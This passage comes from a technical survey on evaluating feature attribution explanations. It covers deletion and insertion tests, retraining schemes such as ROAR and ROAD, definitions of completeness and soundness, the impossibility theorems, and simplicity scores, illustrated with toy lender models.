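Noise between 0 and 1 averages +0.5, so it raises the score when the weights are positive. The deletion test then gives a better result if the feature with the smaller weight is disturbed first, contrary to the second proposition. That proposition holds if the noise has a negative average, or if all the weights are positive and the tester counts the size of each change. If the noise averages zero, a linear model's average score doesn't change and every order ties. The first proposition holds only if the attribution keeps its signs, because zeroing a feature with a negative wᵢxᵢ raises the score, so such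 features belong at the end of the order.

Picard and colleagues' experiments also replace pixels with noise, whereas their proposition adds noise to them. In this example, replacement with noise favours the same order as zeroing. Their broader conclusion still holds after these corrections. The last row of the table shows that switching between two ordinary replacements, zero and the mean, can reverse the order even in a model with two features and no interactions.

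### Should the test use the explanation's own baseline?

A method tends to do well when the test removes features the same way the method does. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows this on images of handwritten digits. Tests that replaced features with zeros favoured attributions computed with zeros, and tests that used a surrogate model favoured attributions computed with that surrogate. Blücher and colleagues found that the advantage was limited in their experiments. On a scale where a random ranking gets 0, Shapley values scored 0.47 when the method and the test both filled gaps from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values computed with the mean colour scored 0.40 on the same test, which was still higher than the 0.35 scored by the best method of any other kind.

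Researchers disagree about whether a test should replace removed features with the same baseline that the attribution method uses. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the dataset's mean colour so that the test doesn't share the black baseline of integrated gradients. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that using different baselines introduces bias, because the baseline is part of what the attribution means. They are right when the test checks a single attribution, because if that attribution gives each pixel's contribution compared with black, replacing pixels with grey tests something else. But when the test compares methods with different baselines, there may be no replacement that is fair to all of them.

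The choice of what replaces removed features can even affect the explanation itself. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce rankings with a high insertion score, so the way they mask pixels in training affects which pixels the network learns to rank first.

### Removing information and keeping the image realistic

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in a region without making the image unnatural to the network. Among the existing replacements they tested, those that removed more information also made the images more unnatural.

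Replacing removed features with generated content can put the removed information back. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation marks the snow as important. When the tester removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with new snow to match the rest of the winter scene, and the classifier's score stays high. The faithful explanation therefore gets a bad deletion score.

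Blücher and colleagues are more favourable to generated content. They replaced random patches of images and measured how long the network stayed confident in its original answer. Confidence lasted longest with patches from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and the results closely resembled those from a transformer that dropped the patches. Confidence fell quickly with patches from other training images, which look natural on their own but contradict the rest of the picture. Two ResNet50s that were trained differently also reacted very differently to plain patches, so a person can't judge by eye what is unnatural to a network.

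The two groups interpret similar evidence in opposite ways. Blücher and colleagues take lasting confidence to mean that the altered images are reliable inputs, while Picard and colleagues take a score that stays high to mean that the replacement has failed to remove information. Confidence alone cannot show which is right, because it stays high both when the network handles a gap well and when the replacement restores what was removed, such as by filling the gap with new snow.

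Picard and colleagues propose replacing removed pixels with pieces of an image made separately for each network. An optimisation program searches for an image that brings the activations just before the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of natural photographs. This replacement removed more information than the fixed replacements while staying closer to the training data. The result is encouraging but partly expected, since an image chosen to minimise activations should do well on a measure of how far the network's outputs fall. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. They don't show that the new replacement ranks attribution methods more correctly, which would require knowing the correct ranking.

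### Retraining the model after removal

Another remedy is to train a new model on the altered images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, trains a network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attributions are good, accuracy should fall sharply.

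Their case for retraining is strong. A ResNet50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs. Under ROAR, three common methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did far better.

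ROAR retrains the model after removing features, so it tests a different model from the one explained. For example, a lender's model might use only salary, in a town where everyone with a salary also has a guarantor. "Salary" is then the right explanation. But if the tester deletes the salaries and retrains, the new model can use the guarantors and lose no accuracy, so the explanation looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both that the model changes and that features can be redundant. In response, they remove several different fractions of the input, which can reveal redundancy but still tests retrained models rather than the original.

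Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of a removed region can also reveal the image's class. If the tester cuts out a bird-shaped region, the hole still looks like a bird. They trained a network only on the outlines of regions removed from small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

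Their solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal hard to detect. They ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. With retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also had little effect on the rankings when the new filling was used. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining and takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. Researchers still use it, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

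This is good evidence against retraining by default, although all eight methods were variants of only two. It doesn't show that ROAD removes enough information, because ROAD's replacement pixels, like the generated snow, are derived from the surrounding image. Rong and colleagues also doubt that the two orders should agree perfectly, because a method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

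Cai and colleagues blame ROAR's surprising results on negative attributions. A pixel that supports "wolf" more than "husky" can get a negative value in the explanation of a husky, even though it helps to tell both animals from a car. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, which leaves such pixels for the retrained network to use. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them. They also retrain only the last layer, which preserves more of the original model and is about a hundred times faster than full retraining.

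On three small datasets, Cai and colleagues' tests ranked integrated gradients first. They had expected this from theory and count it in the tests' favour. But on one transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Cai and colleagues suggest plausible weaknesses in the method that could explain this, but a fault in the test could produce the same result. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the important pixels and found that this barely separated the methods.

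### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher and colleagues change the score instead of the model. They ranked a handful of attribution methods with 40 removal set-ups and got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important pixels first and 23 when they removed the least important first. They trace much of this disagreement to B, the average score of a random ordering of the pixels. For a model whose scores run from 0 to 1, a perfect attribution can beat random by at most B on deletion and by at most 1 − B on insertion, and B depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. Their symmetric relevance gain subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, so its maximum doesn't depend on B. It reduced the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking.

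That experiment used only 100 images. Picard and colleagues tested the same idea with 12 attribution methods, 10 replacements and 14,000 explanations, and found the combined score as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues left out the replacements that remove the most information. The combined score may therefore reduce disagreement among replacements that remove less information, but the choice of replacement still matters.

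Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score can also hide a disagreement unrelated to the replacement. For both toy lenders, this combined score is 0.5 for all six rankings, although each score alone is better for some rankings than for others. With three features, the ranking affects the combined score only through the difference between the Shapley values of the first and last features, and here every Shapley value is 0.5. An engineer who wants to know whether the salary is enough for a loan, or whether the loan depends on it, would have to look at the two scores separately.

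## What does completeness require, and what does it cost?

Researchers have turned completeness, the coverage of a model's behaviour, into four quite different requirements:

| Requirement | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Sum completeness | The attributions add up to the model's score minus the baseline's score |
| Sensitivity-n | For every set of n features, the attributions add up to the fall in the score when those features are removed |
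| Concept completeness | A set of human-readable concepts carries enough information to keep the model accurate |
| Completeness with soundness | The explanation method can justify the model's answer and cannot justify other answers |

Some researchers also call a ranking complete if it has no ties, a circuit complete if it contains every part of a network that contributes to a behaviour, or an explanation complete if it tells users everything they need.

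### Attributions that add up

Sum completeness, also known as efficiency or summation-to-delta, requires that

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − f(b),

where b is the baseline. A model with a single feature shows why people want this. Suppose a lender's score equals the applicant's income up to a cap of 1 and stays at 1 above it. An applicant with an income of 2 scores 1, and an applicant with no income scores 0. The score is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and a gradient attribution gives income no credit for a score that depends on nothing else. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of this shape to argue against plain gradients. A sum-complete attribution has to give income the full point.

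Shapley values are sum-complete because the intermediate scores cancel. If the features enter in the order 2, 1, 3, the rises are v({2}) − v(∅), v({1,2}) − v({2}) and v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}). When they are added, v({2}) and v({1,2}) cancel, which leaves v({1,2,3}) − v(∅). The rises are 1, 0 and 0.5 for the OR lender and 0, 1 and 0.5 for the AND lender, and both sets add up to 1.5. Every other order gives the same total, so the average over all orders does too.

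For integrated gradients, the result comes from calculus. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (slope of f in feature i at the point b + t(x − b)) dt.

Let g(t) = f(b + t(x − b)), the model's score a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the slope in feature i. The attributions therefore sum to the integral of g′(t) from 0 to 1, which equals g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(b) by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

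This derivation needs the slopes to exist along the path, and in the toy models they don't. The straight line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) keeps x1 equal to x2, which is where max and min have a kink. If a program treated both slopes as 0 at a tie, integrated gradients would return (0, 0, 0.5), which sums to 1 less than completeness requires. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the original claim that integrated gradients is always complete was too general for this kind of reason.

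Sum completeness constrains only what the scores add up to. An attribution that gives all 1.5 points to the applicant's favourite colour, which neither lender uses, is still sum-complete. Excluding it requires a further rule, such as one that gives unused features 0.

### The same demand for every subset

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proposed a family of stricter requirements called sensitivity-n. An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if removing any n features lowers the score by exactly the sum of their attributions. When n is the total number of features, this is sum completeness. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by definition, because each feature's attribution is the drop in score when that feature alone is removed.

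The toy models have three features, so n can be 1, 2 or 3. These are the attributions that meet each requirement:

| n | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) |
| 3 | Any that add up to 1.5 | Any that add up to 1.5 |

For either lender, no attribution meets more than one of the three requirements. The requirement for pairs forces the OR lender's attribution for bank history to be 0, although removing the history alone lowers the applicant's score by half a point.

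The conflict comes from interactions. If an attribution is right about single features and about pairs, then removing features i and j together has to cost exactly what removing each of them costs separately:

f(x) − f(x without i and j) = [f(x) − f(x without i)] + [f(x) − f(x without j)].

If the attributions correctly predict how the score changes when any set of features is removed, the score must equal the baseline's score plus a fixed amount for each feature present. The model must therefore be linear in the presence or absence of its features, at least for this input and baseline. Ancona and colleagues say the problem is that one number per feature can't represent how features interact. They state their result for linear models, but it also holds for a nonlinear model such as x1² + x2², because its features do not interact.

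Real networks can come close. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of features of many sizes and correlated the drop in the score with the sum of the removed features' attributions, much as Bhatt and colleagues later did with faithfulness correlation. Occlusion did best when they removed few features and got steadily worse as they removed more, while integrated gradients better captured the effect of removing large sets. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed, and the correlation was nearly perfect for almost every set size. That network apparently treated each word as evidence independent of the words around it.

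### Concepts that preserve accuracy

An attribution over thousands of pixels can add up perfectly and still mean little to a reader. Some researchers therefore explain models with concepts such as "striped" or "has wheels", each represented by a direction in the network's internal activations. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much of the model's accuracy survives when only the concepts get through:

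concept completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)

To measure completeness, each concept is scored by how strongly it is present in each part of the input. A small trained network turns those scores back into activations, and the rest of the original model uses them to make its prediction. Completeness is the accuracy of these predictions above guessing, divided by the full model's accuracy above guessing. If the full model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time and predictions from the concepts alone are right 74% of the time, the completeness is 64/80, or 0.8.

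In an example from Yeh, Kim and colleagues, ten features are the results of coin flips, and the model's output is whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows only nine of the flips can do no better than guess, so leaving out one concept lowers completeness from 1 to 0. They divide the score among the concepts using the Shapley value, which gives each flip a tenth.

A high score means that the concepts carry enough information, but not that the model uses them. In the town where everyone with a salary also has a guarantor, "has a guarantor" would be a complete set of concepts for a lender that looks only at salaries. The formula also compares predictions with the correct labels instead of the model's own answers, so predictions made from the concepts could match the model's accuracy but be wrong in different cases. Research on completeness guarantees continues, for example in *A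 Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026).

### Completeness paired with soundness

A rationale may preserve the model's answer and still be poor evidence for it, because the same method might produce an equally convincing rationale for a wrong answer. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a small photograph of a bird, which the network gave a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 of being a frog. They searched for a set of pixels that would support "frog". When grey replaced the other pixels, the insertion score for "frog" was about 0.71. The pattern of grey pixels can itself influence the network.

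Their remedy comes from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove any false ones. They treat a heat map as a proof that the model gives a certain label to an image. Let f be the model's probability for that label on the full image and g the insertion score of the map made for that label. Apart from an adjustment for very small values,

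- completeness = g/f, or 1 if that is smaller
- soundness = f/g, or 1 if that is smaller

One photograph shows a desk with a computer on it. Gupta and colleagues made maps for both labels with their own method, once with a weak penalty on ragged maps and once with a strong one:

| Label | Model's probability | Insertion score, weak penalty | Insertion score, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
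| Desktop computer | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The ordinary insertion test measures only the top label, and the weak penalty scores higher on it, 0.70 to 0.65. But with the weak penalty, the evidence for "desktop computer" is more than twice as strong as the model's own confidence in that label, so soundness for the label is only about 0.45. With the strong penalty, soundness rises to nearly 0.9, while completeness for "desk" falls only from 1 to 0.97.

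The pattern was similar across 1,000 images from ten classes. The stronger penalty raised average soundness from 0.65 to 0.84 and lowered average completeness only from 0.87 to 0.84. But a high soundness score can be misleading. A method that returns the same map for every label can score well because its maps aren't tailored to the wrong labels and so rarely justify them. Gupta and colleagues found that one existing method owed its good soundness to this, and they recommend their scores as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is safe to rely on.

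In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to meet two requirements, completeness and soundness. One network selects a few concepts to help the classifier, and another selects concepts to mislead it. Completeness is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label when it sees the helpful selection. Soundness is the probability that it gives the correct label or abstains when it sees the misleading one.

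Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, since a classifier that always abstains is perfectly sound but has a completeness of 0. An earlier design that selected pixels came close to this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, with 96% soundness and 15% completeness. Selecting 32 concepts per image raised soundness to nearly 100% and completeness to 83%, slightly above the 81% accuracy of an ordinary network. On the larger ImageNet collection, completeness was 67%, compared with 76% accuracy for the ordinary network. Turan and colleagues define completeness by the correct label, so they measure how well a newly trained classifier works from its selected evidence, not how well an explanation covers an existing model.

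### What a sum-complete attribution can hide

The best-known negative result about completeness concerns attributions that add up. The two lenders are a small example of the problem. Both have the attribution (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but removing the salary alone leaves the OR lender's score unchanged and lowers the AND lender's by 1. An applicant who sees only the attribution would have to guess which lender it came from to predict what would happen if they lost their job.

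Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this (released in 2022, published in a journal in 2024). It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Complete here means sum-complete, with the baseline's score averaged if there are several baseline inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate feature effects, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its own effect were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients when the model is smooth enough.

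The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least some of the baseline values lie outside the range that the user cares about. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

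Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The user knows that the model behaves in one of two ways near the input, for example that the score either rises or falls with income. After seeing the attribution, the user picks one, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of being right when the first possibility is true, and sensitivity the probability of being right when the second is, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is that

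specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

No way of reading the attribution guarantees a total above 1. A user can get 1 without looking at the attribution, either by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or by always picking the second possibility (0 + 1).

The proof works by constructing two models that differ in exactly the way the user is asking about but have the same attribution. Here is an example with one feature, income, which is 1 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline. Each model runs in straight lines between the values shown:

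| Income | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Near the applicant's income, A rises and B falls. Completeness requires the same attribution for both, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because it depends only on the scores at incomes of 0 and 1. Suppose the user says "falls" with probability p on seeing 0.5. The user is then right about A with probability 1 − p and about B with probability p, which add up to 1. Raising the score at an income of 0 would change the attribution without changing either model near the applicant. If that score were 1, both attributions would be 0, although both models react strongly to income. With linearity, the argument also applies to models with many features, since the other features can have their own effects without altering income's attribution.

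People draw such conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That may have been true of those trials, but the values don't establish it.

### Does this happen with real models?

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out attributions working well on most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. They calculate that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. The calculation assumes that the baseline values average zero, although the stated result omits this assumption. How misleading the attribution is depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the input. With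 n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, close to the input at 1, the signs would differ only about 2% of the time.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data, such as credit applications, and three of small images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

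SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, which fits the theorem well, since these methods are neither complete nor tied to a distant baseline. On images, every method was close to random guessing, including plain gradients, so those results need some explanation beyond the theorem.

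Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis, a tester can vary the watermark's pixels at random and check whether the output changes. A tester who knows a limit on how fast the output can change can calculate in advance how many runs are enough. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs of the model detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so this method is practical only for narrow questions. The question about the applicant who might lose a job takes only one extra run, with the salary set to 0.

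Choosing a suitable baseline is another way to answer the same question. With the baseline (0,1,1), which represents an applicant who lacks only the salary, a Shapley attribution gives the salary 0 for the OR lender and 1 for the AND lender. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns behaviour near the input when the baseline is not near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that a complete and linear attribution does not support reliable inferences about the model's behaviour near the input. They also prove that SHAP is both complete and linear, so the two properties are compatible. Later work sometimes misdescribes the first result. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for instance, reports it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

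### Completeness and the slope of the model

An incompatibility result exists for a different pair of properties. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) considers models made of linear pieces, as many neural networks are. Within one piece, the model's output changes at a constant rate with each feature, so one might want the attribution to stay constant too. The paper calls this property weak dependence on the input, and the gradient satisfies it.

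Their example has two features. The model is x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients gives:

| Input | Score | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

All three inputs lie in the second piece, where the score is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. But integrated gradients ranks x2 first for the first input, ties the two for the second, and ranks x1 first for the third, because part of its path runs through the other piece. A fixed pair of numbers can't satisfy sum completeness for all three inputs, because it would have to add up to 6, 8 and 16.

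Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result with a looser definition of completeness, which only requires that someone who has the attribution and the input can recover the score by some formula, not necessarily a sum. This is possible in the example above, since multiplying (3, 1) by the input gives the right score each time. Recovering the score this way fails once the pieces contain constants. The models 3·x1 + x2 and 3·x1 + x2 + 2 have the same gradient, so you can't tell from (3, 1) which of them produced the score. In general, a linear piece with D features has D slopes and one constant, but an attribution has only D numbers. Comparing with a baseline removes the constant if the input and the baseline are in the same piece, but not usually otherwise.

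Strictly, the proof also requires the attribution to vary continuously with the model's parameters. Without that condition, a single number could encode two others by interleaving their digits, although people couldn't interpret the result.

Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by giving attributions to the network's internal constants as well as to its inputs. These "full gradients" stay constant in the required sense within each piece and recover the score exactly. In the example of the lender with the income cap, the full gradients assign the point to a constant in the model and 0 to the applicant's income, which is the result that sum completeness was meant to prevent. They also contain a number for every constant in the network, which is far too many to read. Combining these numbers into a single heat map makes them readable but brings the conflict back.

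### When a full division is what the user wants

The two theorems show that a sum-complete attribution is a poor guide to how a model reacts to small changes, but some users want to know how much each input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments that together grow to 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 dollars into the second ends up with 115,000 dollars. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if two partners each made one of the investments and want to know how much of the final sum came from each, the answer is 105,000 and 10,000 dollars. These amounts have to add up to the final sum, or some of the money would be unaccounted for.

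Completeness has few drawbacks in such cases if the partners agree on the baseline. But it doesn't determine how to divide an interaction, and the Shapley value's equal split is only one way to do so.

Another option is to leave the interaction undivided and give the attribution to the pair. The AND lender then needs two groups, and the OR lender, whose score is x1 + x2 − x1·x2 + 0.5·x3, needs four:

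| Group | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | – | 1 |
| Guarantor | – | 1 |
| Salary and guarantor together | 1 | −1 |
| Bank history | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The predicted score for any subset of features is the sum of the numbers for the groups that the subset fully contains. These predictions match all eight cases for both lenders and distinguish one lender from the other, which attributions to single features can't do. The Shapley attribution is wrong by 0.5 in four of the eight cases, a total error of 2, and no other choice of three numbers has a lower total error for either lender.

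*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves both parts of this claim for larger models. When a score is made of two overlapping products of features, attributions to single features always leave some error. Attributions to the right groups of features leave none, and the number of groups needed is at most the number of terms in the formula.

They also find that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. The total runs over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the average error per subset can still be small. With twelve features, an attribution of all zeros would have a total error of 32 spread over 4,096 subsets, or about 0.008 per subset. However, one of the subsets it gets wrong is the full input, which is the case users usually ask about.

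Finding the right groups is the hard part, since even twelve features have 4,095 possible groups. You et al. train a network to propose up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the input. The original model scores each group separately, and a second trained network weights the scores. The weighted scores add up exactly to the combined system's prediction, which may differ from the original model's prediction for the whole input. The method also doesn't explain how the original model scores each group.

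## What counts as a simple explanation?

An exact description of a model can contain more numbers than anyone would read, so researchers also score explanations on simplicity. Most of these scores measure size, but size has several definitions, and which of two explanations is simpler can depend on the definition used.

### Counting features or weighing them

Three common scores use only the numbers φ₁, φ₂, … in the attribution. For each of them, lower means simpler:

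- nonzero count = the number of features with φᵢ ≠ 0
- L1 sum = |φ₁| + |φ₂| + …
- entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where pᵢ is |φᵢ| divided by the L1 sum

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, use the count, and Bhatt and colleagues use the entropy. Entropy is 0 if one feature has the whole attribution, and highest if all features have equal shares. Here are the scores of two attributions over four features:

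| Attribution | Nonzero count | L1 sum | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 1 | 0.17 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |

The second attribution is simpler by feature count, the first is simpler by entropy, and both have the same L1 sum. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally important features, about 1.2 for the first attribution and 2 for the second. A customer who wants the main reason for a refusal will find it faster in the first, while an auditor who has to check every listed feature will have less work with the second.

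The count is fragile because computed attributions are often tiny but not exactly zero. If we ignore everything below 0.05, the first attribution's count drops from four to one and the ranking reverses. Entropy needs no cut-off, but Subhash and colleagues caution that it may not match how people think of complexity.

Signal processing researchers also have to choose a sparsity score. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common scores against six intuitive requirements, and only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, met them all. Like entropy, it rates the first attribution as sparser, giving it 0.72 and the second 0.5. But one of the requirements is that repeating the whole list should not change the score. A hundred equally important features out of two hundred therefore get the same Gini index as one out of two, although the longer list takes far more work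 to read.

Averaging several explanations, a common way to reduce noise, can make the result less simple. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which each use one feature and have an entropy of 0. The average of the two, (−0.5, 0.5), uses both features and has the highest entropy possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues propose searching between the individual explanations and their average for an explanation whose entropy is no higher than that of any of the originals.

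### Why the L1 sum can't measure sparsity here

Statisticians often add an L1 penalty when they fit a linear model, because it pushes small weights to exactly zero. As a score for attributions, however, the L1 sum can conflict with sum completeness. Suppose that no attribution is negative and that they add up to the model's score minus the baseline's. Each |φᵢ| is then just φᵢ, so

|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … = φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − f(b).

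The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the attribution divides the score. For either lender, the attributions (1.5, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) all have an L1 sum of 1.5, even though they use one, two and three features.

If some attributions are negative, the L1 sum varies, but it measures how much the positive and negative attributions cancel. Let N be the total size of the negative attributions. The positive ones must add up to f(x) − f(b) + N, so the L1 sum is f(x) − f(b) + 2N. The attribution (2, −0.5, 0) uses only two features, but its L1 sum of 2.5 is worse than the 1.5 of the Shapley attribution, which uses three.

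Li and Rangapuram (2016), in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints*, point out this failure for any list of non-negative numbers with a fixed sum. They also prove that no convex penalty can promote sparsity there. A penalty is convex if its value at the average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. The three attributions that give the full 1.5 to a single feature average to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A convex penalty that treats all features alike gives those three the same value, so it can't give the even split a higher one. Li and Rangapuram instead reward a large sum of squares, which is 2.25 for (1.5, 0, 0) and 0.75 for the even split. The drawback is that non-convex penalties are generally much harder for computers to minimise.

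### How many features keep the output?

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also propose effective complexity, a score that requires running the model. The tester fixes the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs, draws the other features at random, and measures the average error compared with the original output. Effective complexity is the smallest k for which this error is below a chosen tolerance.

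The toy models show what the other scores miss. The last two rows of this table count features or groups of features directly, without using a ranking, and set the features left out to 0:

| Measure | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero Shapley values | 3 | 3 |
| L1 sum of the Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Entropy of the Shapley values | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Fewest features that reproduce the score of 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
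| Groups needed to describe all eight cases | 4 | 2 |

Reproducing this applicant's score from the OR lender takes only the bank history and either the salary or the guarantor, while the AND lender requires all three. If half a point of error is acceptable, one input is enough for the OR lender and two are enough for the AND lender. The OR lender is therefore simpler if the goal is to reproduce this applicant's score, but the AND lender is simpler if the goal is to describe the whole model.

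Effective complexity follows the attribution's own ranking, so it also depends on how good that ranking is. The Shapley values tie all three features, so a program has to break the tie. If it lists the salary and the guarantor first, it will need all three features for the OR lender too. Occlusion gives the OR lender the attribution (0, 0, 0.5), which has one nonzero number and an entropy of 0, the simplest possible result by both scores. But the bank history alone yields only 0.5 of the 1.5 points, so the effective complexity for exact reproduction is 2.

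Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez found the same effect with a formula of six inputs, two of which do nothing:

f(x) = ⅔·e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂.

Plain gradients, gradient×input and integrated gradients all gave nonzero attributions to exactly the four active inputs. At the chosen point, x₃ was 0.99, which nearly cancelled the effect of x₂, so three inputs were enough to keep the output close to its original value. The first two methods had an effective complexity of 3. Integrated gradients ranked x₀ below both x₂ and x₃, so its top three left out an input that mattered, and its effective complexity was 4.

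The gap was larger for a network that sorts news by topic. On one excerpt, each method gave nonzero attributions to 25 words, but effective complexity was 17 for gradients, 13 for gradient×input and 6 for integrated gradients. When Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez kept only those 17, 13 or 6 words and replaced the rest at random, the network still chose the same topic 77%, 75% and 76% of the time, respectively. A single excerpt can't show which method is generally better, but it does show that explanations with the same number of nonzero attributions can differ widely in effective complexity.

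Effective complexity is a simplicity score that includes a faithfulness test. The test resembles the sufficiency gap, since both measure whether the named features are enough to preserve the model's output. An evaluator who reports sufficiency and effective complexity as separate properties is partly measuring the same thing twice, so the scores may improve together.

Simplicity scores often agree in practice. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on models that read forms, receipts and other documents. Their four complexity scores included entropy, which needs only the attribution, and effective complexity, which also needs the model and a baseline. They found moderate to strong agreement among several of these scores.

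Saifullah and colleagues also had to decide what counts as one feature. Methods that alter whole words or image patches produce coarser explanations than methods that give a number to every pixel, so their explanations look simpler. To keep methods from scoring better merely because they divide the page into larger pieces, Saifullah and colleagues added up the attributions within each word or patch, adjusted for its size, before scoring them.

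### Substitute models and rules

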